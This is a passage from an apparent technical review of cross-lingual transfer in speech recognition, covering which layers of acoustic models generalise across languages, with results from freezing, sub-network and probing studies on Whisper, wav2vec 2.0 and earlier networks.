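From one hour of target speech onwards, Florian and colleagues found no difference they considered meaningful in any of the four models, or when they took Dholuo or Luganda as the new language. Their threshold was five points, which could hide modest effects. Before the model had any speech in the new language, the donor could matter a great deal. On Luganda, the small Whisper averaged a WER of 93.9% after training on Soga, a close relative, and 159.8% after training on the unrelated Acholi. (A WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

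*Which Languages Transfer Best to Warlpiri?* (Mylvaganam, Ambikairajah and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, using one hour of training speech in Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. A network with Whisper's design, trained only on that hour, had a WER of 86.9%, while Whisper itself, retrained on the same hour, had 41.0%. Retraining Whisper on Assamese before Warlpiri lowered its WER to 32.6%, while starting with Japanese raised it to 49.7%.

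None of the donor languages is related to Warlpiri. Acoustic similarity best predicted success after retraining. Mylvaganam and colleagues measured it by comparing the features that existing speech models compute for each language. The ranking of donors is based on only eight languages and 15 minutes of test speech, so it is weaker evidence than the Kalenjin result, which used almost 15 hours. The drop of 45.9 points from random weights to Whisper is much too large for the small sample to cast doubt on it.

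Language family is an unreliable guide to which language transfers best in other collections too. Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *DonorRank*, retrained a multilingual model on up to 7 hours of speech in one language and applied it directly to another. On Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, the word error rate was 87.2% after retraining on Sadri, its closest relative in the set by family, and 52.2% after retraining on Chhattisgarhi. This may be partly because the collection contains little Sadri.

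Among 19 African languages from several families, a language's closest relative was usually the best donor or close to it. Some of that advantage may come from a shared script rather than similar sounds. Amharic was the best donor for Tigrinya, and Dhasmana and colleagues note that the two are the only Semitic languages in the set and use the same script.

### New languages in 2025 and 2026

Current models can transcribe a new language without further training. Keren and colleagues removed 32 languages from the transcribed training data of Omnilingual ASR and tested the models on them. With a single linear output layer on top of the encoder, the model got 26.3% of characters wrong on average. A version with a Transformer decoder got 31.0% wrong. They then trained the decoder to use a few transcribed examples supplied with the recording. With ten examples in the new language and no change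 to the model's weights, the error rate fell to 14.4%.

Many of the remaining errors have little to do with acoustics. German was one of the languages left out, and for the phrase "was kommt als nächstes" the model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes". This sounds nearly right when read aloud, so the model had recognised the sounds but did not spell them the German way. With examples, it wrote "was komt als nächstes". Such errors support the idea that acoustic features carry over to a new language, since the difficulty arises later, when the model turns sounds into letters.

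The languages here are "new" in a weaker sense than in 2013, because the encoder had first trained on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio. That audio very probably included German and may have included most of the other 31 languages. The experiment therefore tests transfer to languages without transcripts, but perhaps not to languages the encoder has never encountered.

New recording conditions can harm speech recognition as much as a new language does. Keren and colleagues trained one model without the recordings they had collected for the project, many of them noisy and spontaneous, and tested it on those recordings. For languages absent from its training data, the model's character error rate was 47.0%, compared with 22.6% for a model trained on everything. For 13 languages that it had learned from other collections, the rate was 39.5%, compared with 11.5%. The increase in errors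 was slightly larger for the familiar languages, so most of it probably came from unfamiliar voices, noise and styles of speech.

The same caution applies to newer benchmarks. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports an average WER of 52.3% on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages for the largest Omnilingual model, and 31.5% for an Omnilingual model retrained on that collection. The best retrained model beat the best model not retrained on it by 48.5 points in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but did not beat it in Lingala. *WaxalNet* attributes this difference to uneven coverage of the languages in earlier training. The average gap therefore reflects both unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar recordings.

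Transfer can also work through similarity to one training language, without features common to all languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes a speech encoder for 177 languages that produces one vector for each sentence. Its developers trained another version without ten of those languages, each similar to some that remained. This version still supported useful translation from the ten into English. *Omnilingual SONAR* attributes this to the encoder placing speech in an unfamiliar language where it would place speech in a similar language it was trained on. A Spanish recogniser might work on Portuguese for the same reason, which would not show that its features are language-independent.

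### What moving all the layers leaves open

Every experiment in this section that reuses a donor's features transfers a whole stack of layers at once, so none of them isolates what the lower layers contribute. In Huang's network, the bottom layers might pass the spectral features on almost unchanged while the top layers do all the useful processing, or the bottom layers might do the useful processing while the top layers add little. Freezing the stack and training a new softmax would give the same WER in either case.

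Success with frozen layers implies only a little about the lower ones. If the last hidden layer separates the phones of English, every layer below it must have preserved the differences between them, because a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. But a lower layer could preserve these differences by merely passing on the spectral features.

The new softmax uses the output of the last hidden layer, which should be the most specialised according to the argument for depth. For English, this output still worked better than features learned from 9 or even 36 hours of English. In shared-hidden-layer networks, then, any specialisation in the last hidden layer does not prevent it from being useful to a new language.

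It is just as hard to tell which layer causes a shortfall. Veselý's features may have lost information about Vietnamese tones in the first hidden layer or in the bottleneck above it. Training on 36 hours of English improved on the four-language layers by 0.8 points, but the improvement could have come from changes anywhere in the network.

Keren and colleagues trained a model's decoder to use examples of a language, and compared freezing the encoder with letting it change during this training. Given five examples of a new language, the model had a character error rate of 26.5% if the encoder stayed frozen and 19.3% if it could change. Neither version trained on transcripts of the new languages. The difference shows that the encoder had to adapt to the use of examples, but it does not show that any of its layers were tied to particular languages.

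To learn about the lower layers, researchers have to treat them differently from the upper layers in the same network, as Heigold and colleagues did when they adapted their English network to Portuguese.

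## Varying which layers are shared, separate or frozen

Heigold and colleagues varied how many layers they froze when adapting their English network to European Portuguese. The network had four hidden layers and had been trained on 3,000 hours of American English. They continued training it on 100 hours of Portuguese, updating every layer in one run and only the top three, two or one (counting the output layer) in others. Because the runs differ only in how many layers stay frozen, comparing them shows how far up the network the English features remain good enough for Portuguese.

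### Freezing the lower layers of an English network

Heigold and colleagues plotted the word error rate of each run against training time. Starting from English layers gave lower error rates and faster convergence than starting from random weights. Freezing the lower layers helped avoid overfitting. Retraining only the top two layers gave the best balance on these curves, so the multilingual network shares the bottom three hidden layers.

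The table gives word error rates in per cent for three of the eleven languages and dialects.

| Language | Hours of speech | From scratch | English network, all layers retrained | English network, top two retrained | Joint multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese | 100 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,450 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Basque | 80 | 16.3 | not reported | 16.2 | 15.4 |

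For European Portuguese, freezing three of the four hidden layers raised the WER by 0.1 points compared with retraining the whole network. In the smallest test set, which has 25,000 words, that would be 25 words. For Brazilian Portuguese, the frozen layers did better than retrained ones by 0.4 points, even though 1,450 hours of training data should be plenty for learning lower layers from scratch. These results are good evidence that the lower layers of an English network suit Portuguese.

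It is weaker evidence about where the general layers end. The two retrained layers contain about half of the network's 28 million weights, so they had a lot of capacity to compensate for shortcomings in the layers below. Heigold and colleagues also did not report results for multilingual networks that shared two or four hidden layers. The case for placing the division after layer 3 of 4 therefore rests on training time as well as accuracy in freezing experiments with one target language.

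The donor's language seems to have mattered little. Heigold and colleagues also started the European Portuguese network from networks trained on other languages, including Brazilian Portuguese, and got results similar to those from English. If the layers were closely tied to their language, Brazilian Portuguese should have been the better donor. However, the English network had trained on twice as much speech, which could have made up for the difference.

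Basque is a useful case because it is unrelated to any other known language, while the other ten in the multilingual network are all Romance. The frozen English layers lowered the WER by only 0.1 points for Basque, compared with 0.8 for European Portuguese, although Basque had less speech of its own to train on and so more to gain. Joint training lowered the Basque WER by 0.9 points, a relative gain of 6%, the same as for European Portuguese. Basque could therefore share the bottom three layers with languages from another family. But Basque speakers live among speakers of Spanish and French, so the sounds of Basque may be closer to those of its neighbors than its ancestry suggests.

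### Damage from splitting a trained network

If accuracy falls when more layers are frozen, the obvious explanation is that the frozen layers are too specialised. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found a second cause by adding a control to this kind of experiment. They worked with images. They split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at random into halves A and B, and trained one eight-layer network on each half. Then, for each depth n from 1 to 7, they built two new networks:

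- **The transfer network** took its first n layers from the network trained on A and kept them frozen. The layers above started from random weights and trained on B.
- **The control network** was the same, except that its first n layers came from the network trained on B. It therefore returned to the task its frozen layers had learned.

The control should perform as well as the original network, since its frozen layers are known to support a good solution for B. It did so with one or two frozen layers. With three to six it did worse, most clearly at four and five, and with seven it was almost back to normal. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers come to depend on each other in complicated ways during joint training. When the lower layers are fixed, training new upper layers does not always recover a matching solution. Near the output there is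 little left to relearn, so the problem mostly disappears.

The loss from specialisation is the gap between the transfer network and the control. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Accuracy fell at layers 3 to 5, but mostly because of the split itself, so without the control these layers would have looked much more specialised than they were. Specialisation accounted for most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7.

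Features also transferred less well between dissimilar tasks. Random halves of ImageNet resemble each other, since both contain several breeds of dog and kinds of cat. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, freezing seven transferred layers reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for random halves. The gap between similar and dissimilar tasks widened as they froze more layers. If languages behave in the same way, more layers will seem general in a test on closely related languages than in a test on distant ones.

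Heigold and colleagues ran no such control, which would have meant freezing the lower layers of a network trained on Portuguese and retraining the rest on the same Portuguese speech. The omission hardly affects their main result, because their frozen layers did almost as well as retrained ones, and damage from splitting the network could only have made them look worse. But it does make it harder to tell how far up the language-independent layers extend, because any extra errors from freezing the fourth hidden layer too could come from specialisation, from the split, or from having only the output layer left to adjust. The same caution applies to Huang's frozen layers, although those experiments retrained only the output layer, and Yosinski and colleagues found little damage from splitting a network just below that layer.

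Effects of layer depth can be mistaken for effects of language, since results can vary widely between layers even when only one language is involved. In *Losses Can Be Blessings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 Transformer model trained on untranscribed English and adapted it to recognise English using one hour of transcribed speech. They kept the model's weights fixed and learned only which connections to switch off, in one group of three layers at a time. The WER was 85.7% when they adjusted layers 1 to 3, 55.0% for layers 4 to 6, 24.6% for layers 7 to 9, and 35.1% for layers 10 to 12. Adjusting all 12 layers gave 18.0%.

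Fu and colleagues take this to mean that early layers extract general phonetic features and later ones are specific to the task. The upper layers needed adjusting even though the language stayed the same, because the model was originally trained to identify blanked-out audio, not to transcribe it. If the researchers had moved the model from English to Swahili, the same results would have seemed to show that upper layers specialise in a language. A study that adapts a self-supervised model to a new language changes both the task and the language, so it needs a same-language comparison to separate their effects.

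### Giving each language its own upper layers

Freezing tests whether layers transfer. Researchers test whether layers can be shared by training one network on all the languages at once and varying how many layers each language has to itself. Bell and colleagues observed in 2014 that some designs separated only the output layer, while others also separated the last hidden layer.

In *Very Deep Multilingual Convolutional Neural Networks for LVCSR*, Sercu, Puhrsch and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of dividing a network into shared layers and layers separate for each language. They used 3 hours of speech in each of six languages: Kurmanji, Tok Pisin, Cebuano, Kazakh, Telugu and Lithuanian. The lower layers of their networks were convolutional, so each applied the same small filters at every point in time and frequency. The top three or four layers, including the output layer, were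 fully connected, so every unit had its own weight for every input. For all the designs they tried, it was best to share the convolutional layers and the lowest fully connected layer, and to keep all higher layers separate. Separating the lowest fully connected layer as well caused "strong degradation".

This result agrees with the claim that lower layers are general and upper ones specific, but the number of weights could explain it equally well. The lowest fully connected layer receives the whole output of the convolutional layers, and Sercu and colleagues say it holds most of the network's weights. In the design they used for most of these experiments, the dimensions imply about 17 million weights in that layer, 4 million in the next one, and a quarter of a million in all four convolutional layers. Each language had about one million frames of speech. If each language had its own copy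 of the lowest fully connected layer, each copy would have to learn 17 million weights from those frames alone, and would probably do badly even if the best features differed from language to language.

A better test would give each language its own convolutional layers. The claim describes these layers as the most general, and separating them would add only about 1.3 million weights across the six languages. Sercu and colleagues do not report that experiment. They also give no error rates for the divisions they did compare, so the size of the degradation is unknown. They do report the overall benefit of joint training. In one design with six convolutional layers, training on all six languages instead of one lowered the WER by 2.4 points (Telugu) to 5.2 points (Tok Pisin).

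Separating a hidden layer makes much less difference when there is more training speech. In *Multilingual Hierarchical MRASTA Features for ASR*, Tüske, Schlüter and Ney trained a network on about 800 hours of French, English, German and Polish. It had five shared hidden layers, a shared bottleneck of 60 units, and one more hidden layer below the output layers. Giving each language its own version of that last hidden layer lowered the WER from 17.1% to 16.8% for French, from 16.4% to 16.2% for German and from 12.6% to 12.4% for Polish, and left English at 19.7%.

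The final recogniser combined the bottleneck's output with ordinary spectral features and did not use the layers above the bottleneck. The separate layers could therefore help only by changing what the layers beneath them learned during training. The small gain vanished once the recogniser adapted its features to each speaker with a linear transformation. Tüske and colleagues suggest that such a transformation also adapts the features to the language. If so, any differences between languages that remained in the bottleneck's output were simple enough for a linear transformation to remove.

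The same paper shows that features from just below the output can be less useful even when the language stays the same, so results from the top of a network need careful interpretation. In networks trained and tested on French alone, the bottleneck features gave a WER of 17.7% when the bottleneck was directly below the output, and 17.3% at best when one to three hidden layers separated the two.

Tong, Garner and Bourlard tested depth more directly in *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Multilingual Speech Recognition Training* by inserting a few language-specific weights at one hidden layer at a time. Earlier work had found that adapting a network to individual speakers works best in the lower layers, but they expected adapting to languages to work best in the higher layers. Their networks had six hidden layers of 2,000 units and trained on 15 to 23 hours each of French, German,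 Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In the simplest method, each language has its own factor between 0 and 2 for every unit in the chosen layer, so the network can strengthen some features and weaken others for that language.

Tong and colleagues adapted layer 1 of 6 in a shared-hidden-layer network and found no consistent gain. French improved by at most 0.2 points, while Spanish got worse by 0.2 to 0.4. We would expect this if the first layer already suited every language, but they did not adapt the higher layers of this network for comparison.

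They did compare depths in a second network, which had one output layer for a universal set of phones instead of an output layer per language. Adapting any one of layers 1, 3 and 6 lowered the average error rate. Adapting layer 6 helped most, as they had predicted, but adapting layer 3 helped least, so the need for language-specific weights did not rise steadily from the bottom of the network to the top. One possible reason, raised earlier in the argument for depth, is that some differences between languages, or between their recordings, are simple acoustic ones that a network can best correct near the input.

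The largest gains came from giving each language its own output weights over the universal phones. This reduced the German error rate from 18.5% to 16.3%, while the scaling factors at layer 6 reduced it to 18.0%. Here too, the number of language-specific weights changes along with depth. Each language has 16 million weights of its own in the output layer (8,000 phone states times the 2,000 units below them), but only 2,000 scaling factors in a hidden layer.

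### Sub-networks chosen by training

In all these designs an engineer decides in advance which layers belong to which language. Other methods determine this through training, separately for each weight. Researchers usually take a network trained on all the languages, train it further on one of them, and then remove the weights closest to zero, assuming these matter least for that language. The remaining weights form the language's sub-network. If θ stands for all the weights and mₖ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the weights kept for language k, then language k uses the network mₖ ⊙ θ, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Researchers then train all the sub-networks together, so each weight is trained only on the languages whose sub-networks include it, which may be several or just one.

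*Learning ASR pathways* (Yang, Tjandra and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a 30-layer recogniser for English, French, Italian and Dutch, keeping 29.4% of the weights for each language. *Language Adaptive Cross-lingual Speech Representation Learning with Sparse Sharing Sub-networks* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a self-supervised model of ten languages, keeping 60% for each. As controls, both papers also tested a single sub-network for all the languages and separate sub-networks chosen at random.

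| Weights each language uses | Yang and colleagues: average WER (%) | Lu and colleagues: average phone error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| One sub-network for all languages | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Separate sub-networks, chosen at random | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Separate sub-networks, chosen for each language | 14.8 | 13.0 |

Choosing the weights for each language gave the lowest error rate in both studies, including when compared with using the whole network. The random controls show that the choice of weights matters as well as the separation. Because a language benefits from having some weights of its own, these networks can't be fully shared without some loss of accuracy. Languages with a lot of speech data gained most in Lu's experiments. In the best version, the average error rate fell by 2.3 points for Spanish, French and Italian and by 1.0 for the other languages.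 This would make sense if joint training had forced the larger languages into compromises that the smaller ones needed more.

Even so, the sub-networks share many of their weights. The four that Yang and colleagues found together cover 45% of the network's weights, whereas four random selections of the same size would cover about 75%. They also compared two ways of selecting weights, and the one that produced more overlap gave the lower error rate, although it used fewer weights in total.

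Fixing the sub-networks in advance may be a limitation. In *Dynamic ASR Pathways*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) let them change during training. When French and Dutch started from one common sub-network, letting each language adapt its own lowered their average WER from 15.7% to 13.8%. When each language started from a separate sub-network containing half the weights, and training gradually removed more, the average was 12.7%, compared with 13.5% for fixed sub-networks. The two languages together then used 34% of the network's weights instead of 36%, so they shared slightly more, though some weights remained separate.

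### What overlap between sub-networks means

Much of the overlap between different languages' sub-networks comes from the procedure used to find them, so high overlap is weak evidence for language-independent features. *PARP* (2021) reports an experiment in which wav2vec 2.0 models were trained further on one of ten languages, and then the smallest half of their weights was removed. The remaining sub-networks for any two languages overlapped by more than 90%. (Overlap is the number of weights in both sub-networks divided by the number in either, and random selection would give 33%.) They overlapped just as much with the sub-network left when the model was not first trained further on any particular language. Overlap was also that high in a model whose earlier training was entirely in English. Brief further training changes few weights enough to affect which ones are largest, so the sub-networks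 mostly reflect their common starting point.

Even when two languages use mostly the same weights, the few that differ can matter a lot. Storey, Harte and Bell (2025), in *Language Bias in Self-Supervised Learning For Automatic Speech Recognition*, made English and Spanish sub-networks of XLS-R, a model trained on 128 languages, by keeping only 10% of the weights in its Transformer layers. The two sub-networks overlapped by 81%, compared with about 5% for random selection. After retraining on Spanish, the English sub-network got 28.5% of characters wrong, not far from the Spanish sub-network's 23.3%. After retraining on English, the Spanish sub-network got 98.0% of characters wrong, compared with 31.8% for the English one.

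Storey and colleagues also found that language family did not determine the overlap. Catalan and Asturian are close relatives of Spanish, but both overlapped more with English. Catalan overlapped 80.8% with English and 78.8% with Spanish, and Asturian 84.7% and 81.0%. English made up 15.9% of the speech XLS-R had trained on, and Spanish 5.1%. Storey and colleagues conclude that the model builds on what it learned from English when learning a new or rare language. Another possibility is that further training on English, and on Asturian, changed the model less than training on Spanish did. The English sub-network was the closest to the original model's, which fits this explanation. Under either explanation, the weights that languages share may come more from the dominant training language than from anything universal about speech. That counts against the fourth reading, that the features are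 independent of the training language.

Testing the claim about lower layers requires knowing how overlap changes with depth, and the evidence on this is thin. Yang and colleagues and Storey and colleagues give overlaps for the network as a whole. Lu and colleagues compared removing the same share of weights from every layer with letting the procedure decide how many to remove from each. The phone error rates were 12.9% and 13.0%, so letting the share vary between layers brought no advantage. But two languages can keep the same number of weights in a layer without keeping the same weights, so this result doesn't show how overlap changes with depth.

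Fu and colleagues come closest to measuring the bottom of the network. They learned which connections to switch off for each of 11 languages, again without changing the weights, and compared the selections in the first Transformer layer. Languages with similar sets of phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words) tended to have similar selections, with a correlation of 0.53 across language pairs. This pattern would not appear if every language used the first layer in the same way, so some connections there evidently matter more to some languages than to others. The correlation does not measure the size of these differences, which could be small compared with those in higher layers.

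### Language experts in Whisper

Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of sharing in Whisper in *Efficient Multilingual ASR Finetuning via LoRA Language Experts*. They adapted a version with 24 encoder layers to eight languages, including Chinese, English, Vietnamese and Cantonese. They froze its original weights and trained a set of small corrections for each language, called a language expert. For a weight matrix W, the expert for language j uses W + BⱼAⱼ, where Bⱼ and Aⱼ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W.

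The experts work only if the language of the speech is known in advance. To remove that requirement, Li and colleagues merged the experts in the lowest 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 encoder layers into one set of corrections for all the languages. A small classifier then identified the language from the merged layers' output and selected the expert for the layers above.

When the language was known in advance, merging more layers raised the average error rate, from 7.7% with separate experts throughout to 8.6% with the lowest 20 of 24 layers merged. When the language was unknown, merging 20 layers gave the lowest error rate, 9.3%, because merging only 8 left the classifier with features too poor to identify the language. The choice of 20 is therefore a compromise between recognising words and recognising languages, and does not mark the point where general features end.

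Merging may also hurt performance for a reason unrelated to language. Li and colleagues average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiply the results. With two languages and equal weighting, this gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁). The last two terms combine matrices from different experts that never trained together. This could cause damage much like what Yosinski and colleagues found when they split co-adapted layers. The equivalent control would merge two experts trained separately on the same language.

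Other results in the paper suggest that how the model is trained matters at least as much as how many layers are shared. When all eight languages shared one set of corrections in every layer, the average error rate was 9.7% when the language was known. When Li and colleagues trained such a set to imitate the separate experts layer by layer, the rate fell to 8.7%, almost as low as when only the lowest 20 encoder layers were shared.

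## Comparing networks trained on different languages

The fourth reading concerns whether the lower layers would have turned out differently if the network had trained on another language. To find out, researchers train two or more networks of the same design on different languages and give them the same recordings. Experiments that share, freeze or merge layers do not answer this question, because they measure how well one network's layers serve several languages.

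Researchers compare networks trained on different languages by their error rates after further training, the accuracy of probes, or the way each network groups recordings by similarity. Any of these methods can miss a difference that another detects. Comparing the networks unit by unit does not work because training starts from random weights. A unit that responds to voicing in one network may respond to pitch in another, even when both were trained on the same German speech.

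### Pretraining on untranscribed foreign speech

In *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in DNN-Based LVCSR* (2012), Swietojanski, Ghoshal and Renals built German speech recognisers whose hidden layers they had first trained on untranscribed audio in German, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish or a mixture of all four.

This pretraining builds the network from the bottom up. It treats each pair of neighbouring layers as a probability model called a restricted Boltzmann machine. The pair has the energy E(v, h) = −vᵀWh − bᵀv − aᵀh, where v and h are the values in the lower and upper layers, W holds the weights between the layers, and a and b are offsets. The probability of v and h occurring together is proportional to exp(−E). The lowest pair uses a variant for continuous inputs. Training adjusts the weights to make the values that occur in real speech more probable. The weights then stay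 fixed while the upper layer's output serves as v for the next pair. Once all the hidden layers are pretrained, the researchers add a softmax layer and train the whole network on transcribed German.

The table gives word error rates in per cent for three amounts of transcribed German.

| Pretraining audio | Hours of that audio | 1 hour transcribed | 5 hours transcribed | 15 hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
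| None | 0 | 33.5 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| German | 15 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Portuguese | 26 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| Spanish | 22 | 28.4 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| Swedish | 22 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 20.2 |
| All four | 85 | 28.7 | 22.7 | 20.1 |

With 1 hour of transcribed German, pretraining lowered the word error rate by about 5 points, and the choice of pretraining language changed it by only 0.5 points. German audio was never the best choice for pretraining, and 85 hours of mixed audio did no better than 15 hours of German. Swietojanski and colleagues concluded that this kind of pretraining learns largely language-independent characteristics of human speech.

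Equal error rates do not show that the networks learned the same features, because every layer could change during the German training, which may have removed any differences left by the pretraining. When Huang and colleagues froze hidden layers that had been trained without transcripts, the network did worse than one trained from scratch, so the features from this early kind of pretraining were not much use by themselves.

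Pretraining may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with speech. Swietojanski and colleagues cite the view that pretraining is a form of regularisation, which limits overfitting by restricting the weights that later training can reach. If that is the whole benefit, pretraining on audio of traffic or music might have worked too, but their experiment had no such control.

### Probing models of four languages

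Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, studied four wav2vec 2.0 models without training them further. Each model had been trained on one language: English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. All four have the same design, with 12 Transformer layers on top of a stack of convolutional layers. They ran speech in these four languages and in Thai through every model, and through an untrained copy with random weights. They recorded the output of layer 0 (the top of the convolutional stack) and of Transformer layers 1 to 12.

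A linear probe was trained to identify each phone in the recordings from a layer's output, averaged over the phone's duration. The training set had about 25,000 of these averages, and the probe chose among 38 to 51 phones, depending on the language. Other probes were trained to identify the speaker or, in the three tonal languages, the tone. Each probe was tested on 10,000 examples, so its measured accuracy is reliable to within about one percentage point.

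In almost every combination of model and test language, accuracy for phones and tones rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. A matched-language advantage, where a model represents its own training language better than models of other languages do, appeared only around layers 4 to 6. From there, accuracy kept rising for the matched model but levelled off or began to drop for the others. The gap was fairly small in most cases. The comparison of Mandarin and English models mentioned earlier also found no advantage at layer 0.

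wav2vec 2.0 has seven convolutional layers beneath its 12 Transformer layers, so Transformer layer 4 is already more than halfway up the network. Counting from the audio, the advantage begins around layers 11 to 13 of 19.

The amount of training audio ranged from 960 hours for English and 1,000 for Mandarin to 7,600 for French and 13,000 for Vietnamese. More audio should help a model on every test language, so the amount of audio cannot explain why the English model, which had the least, had an advantage on English. But it could explain why some advantages were larger than others. The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, and Gubian and colleagues suggest this is because the Vietnamese model had the most audio and the most varied audio, including speech from YouTube.

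Similar recordings may explain part of the advantage models had when tested on their training language. The English model was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and the English test recordings came from the same collection. If this similarity raised the model's scores on English, the effect of language is even smaller than the measured advantage.

Unlike the phone and tone probes, the speaker probes showed no matched-language advantage. They did best around layers 2 to 4 and worse in layers 5 to 9, where the advantage for phones and tones was clearest. The layers that seem most language-neutral are therefore also the ones that best preserve information about the speaker. This suggests that their features are still close to the sound itself, which would make them general only in a weak sense.

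The top layers of these models are a poor place to look for specialisation. Probe accuracy fell sharply at layer 11 of 12 in the English and French models, and the speaker probes on layers 11 and 12 of the French model did worse than those on the untrained model. Gubian and colleagues have no explanation for this but suspect the wav2vec 2.0 design, because its layers 11 and 12 also stood out from the layers of other designs in some results of an earlier study.

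### Arrangement of phones, tones and voices

Probes can be equally accurate on two models that arrange the information differently, so Gubian and colleagues also compared how the four models separate phones, tones and speakers.

They averaged the vectors for each phone and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differ most. They did the same for speakers and tones. Then they removed the speaker directions from the phone averages and measured what share of the variance remained. A share of 1 means that the two sets of directions are at right angles, so a change of speaker does not move a vector along any direction that distinguishes phones.

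Phones and speakers were close to this ideal in every model, regardless of the training or test language. Tones and speakers were somewhat less separate, and their separation was greatest when a model trained on a tonal language processed that same language.

The separation between tones and phones depended mainly on the test language, and was greatest for Mandarin, smaller for Vietnamese and smallest for Thai. In the test recordings, a syllable's consonants and vowel also predict its tone least well in Mandarin and best in Thai. The models' features thus reflected a statistical property of the speech they were processing, even in Thai, which none of them had trained on. Gubian and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 encodes speech in a largely language-independent way, with some specialisation in the middle and later layers.

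This is good evidence for a loose version of the fourth reading, that the lower layers contain similar amounts of phonetic information, similarly organised, whatever the training language. It is weaker evidence about multilingual networks, because each model was trained on a single language. A network trained on 23 languages might learn different features from any of these four.

### Dutch, English and multilingual training

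de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, included such a network. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with three others of the same design. One had trained on 960 hours of English, one on 100,000 hours of speeches in the European Parliament in 23 languages, and one on 600 hours of sounds other than speech. The multilingual model's training audio included 4,500 hours of Dutch, more than five times as much as the Dutch model's.

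The models again differed little at the output of the convolutional layers, and a Dutch advantage emerged within the Transformer. The advantage was clear when the researchers trained a probe to name 37 Dutch phones, but much less clear in an ABX test, which involves no training. In that test, A and X are two examples of the same phone, B is a different phone, and the model succeeds if its vectors for A and X are more alike than those for A and B.

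De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that Dutch-specific information occupies a small part of the vectors. A probe can learn to concentrate on that part, whereas the plain distance used in an ABX test weights all parts of the vector equally. An ABX test that finds no effect of training language is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

They then trained each model further on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch. The table gives word error rates in per cent on five test sets.

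| Pretraining | CGN (read speech) | Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | Common Voice (read speech) | IFADV (conversation) | N-Best (news and telephone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| Multilingual | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 78.8 | 37.2 |
| English | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| Sounds other than speech | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 94.9 | 75.7 |

English pretraining led to about twice as many errors as Dutch pretraining on four of the five sets. In 2012, by contrast, the pretraining language hardly mattered. The most likely reason for the difference is that wav2vec 2.0 learns much more from untranscribed audio than a restricted Boltzmann machine does, including more that is specific to one language. The restricted Boltzmann machine probably learned little beyond general properties of sound, which transfer between languages.

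The multilingual model's results also seem to be evidence against the first reading, since 23 languages shared its layers and it did worse on Dutch than the Dutch model. However, its Dutch training data came entirely from parliamentary speeches, while the Dutch model was trained on conversations, interviews, news and audiobooks. The Dutch model's training audio also came from the same three collections as the first three test sets. It still did better by 12 to 13 points on the other two test sets, but those contain conversation and news, which were also in its training data. It is therefore unclear how much of the Dutch model's lead is due to language and how much to the style of speech.

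### Features of speech and features of sound

In the Dutch comparison, even the model trained on street noise and other non-speech sounds learned something useful, since it got 43.5% of words wrong on the easiest test set rather than all of them. Some features that seem common to all languages may therefore be common to all sounds. A network trained without speech gives a baseline for telling these two kinds of features apart.

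Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, used this baseline and kept training hours equal. They trained separate wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch, with identical settings, on about 600 hours each of French, English, Mandarin and non-speech sound. They then used linear regression on each layer to predict the spectrum, phone, word and overall sentence content of English recordings.

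Training improved the prediction of every property, but only the phone, word and sentence predictions appeared to depend on whether a model had trained on speech and whether that speech was English. The spectrum was easiest to predict near the bottom of the Transformer in all three speech models, which agrees with what Gubian and colleagues found in models trained on unequal hours of speech. This suggests that the lowest Transformer layers best represent properties that are not specific to speech or to any one language.

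The layer at which English phones were easiest to predict also differed between models. Counting all 19 layers, it was about layer 11 in the French model, layer 12 in the Mandarin model and layer 15 in the English model. So the English model's representation of English phones kept improving for several layers after the others had stopped. But a late peak doesn't necessarily mean that a model was trained on the language being tested, because the non-speech model peaked at about layer 16.

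Brain recordings give a rough idea of how much each kind of training contributes. Millet and colleagues used the models' layers to predict brain activity in people listening to stories, and expressed the accuracy as a share of the best attainable. For English listeners, the average was 13.9% with an untrained model, 16.4% after training on non-speech sound, 17.6% after training on a foreign language, and 18.8% after training on English. The gain from training on non-speech sound was therefore about twice the further gain from using foreign speech instead, or from using English instead of foreign speech. These figures combine all the layers, so they do not show which layers account for the differences.

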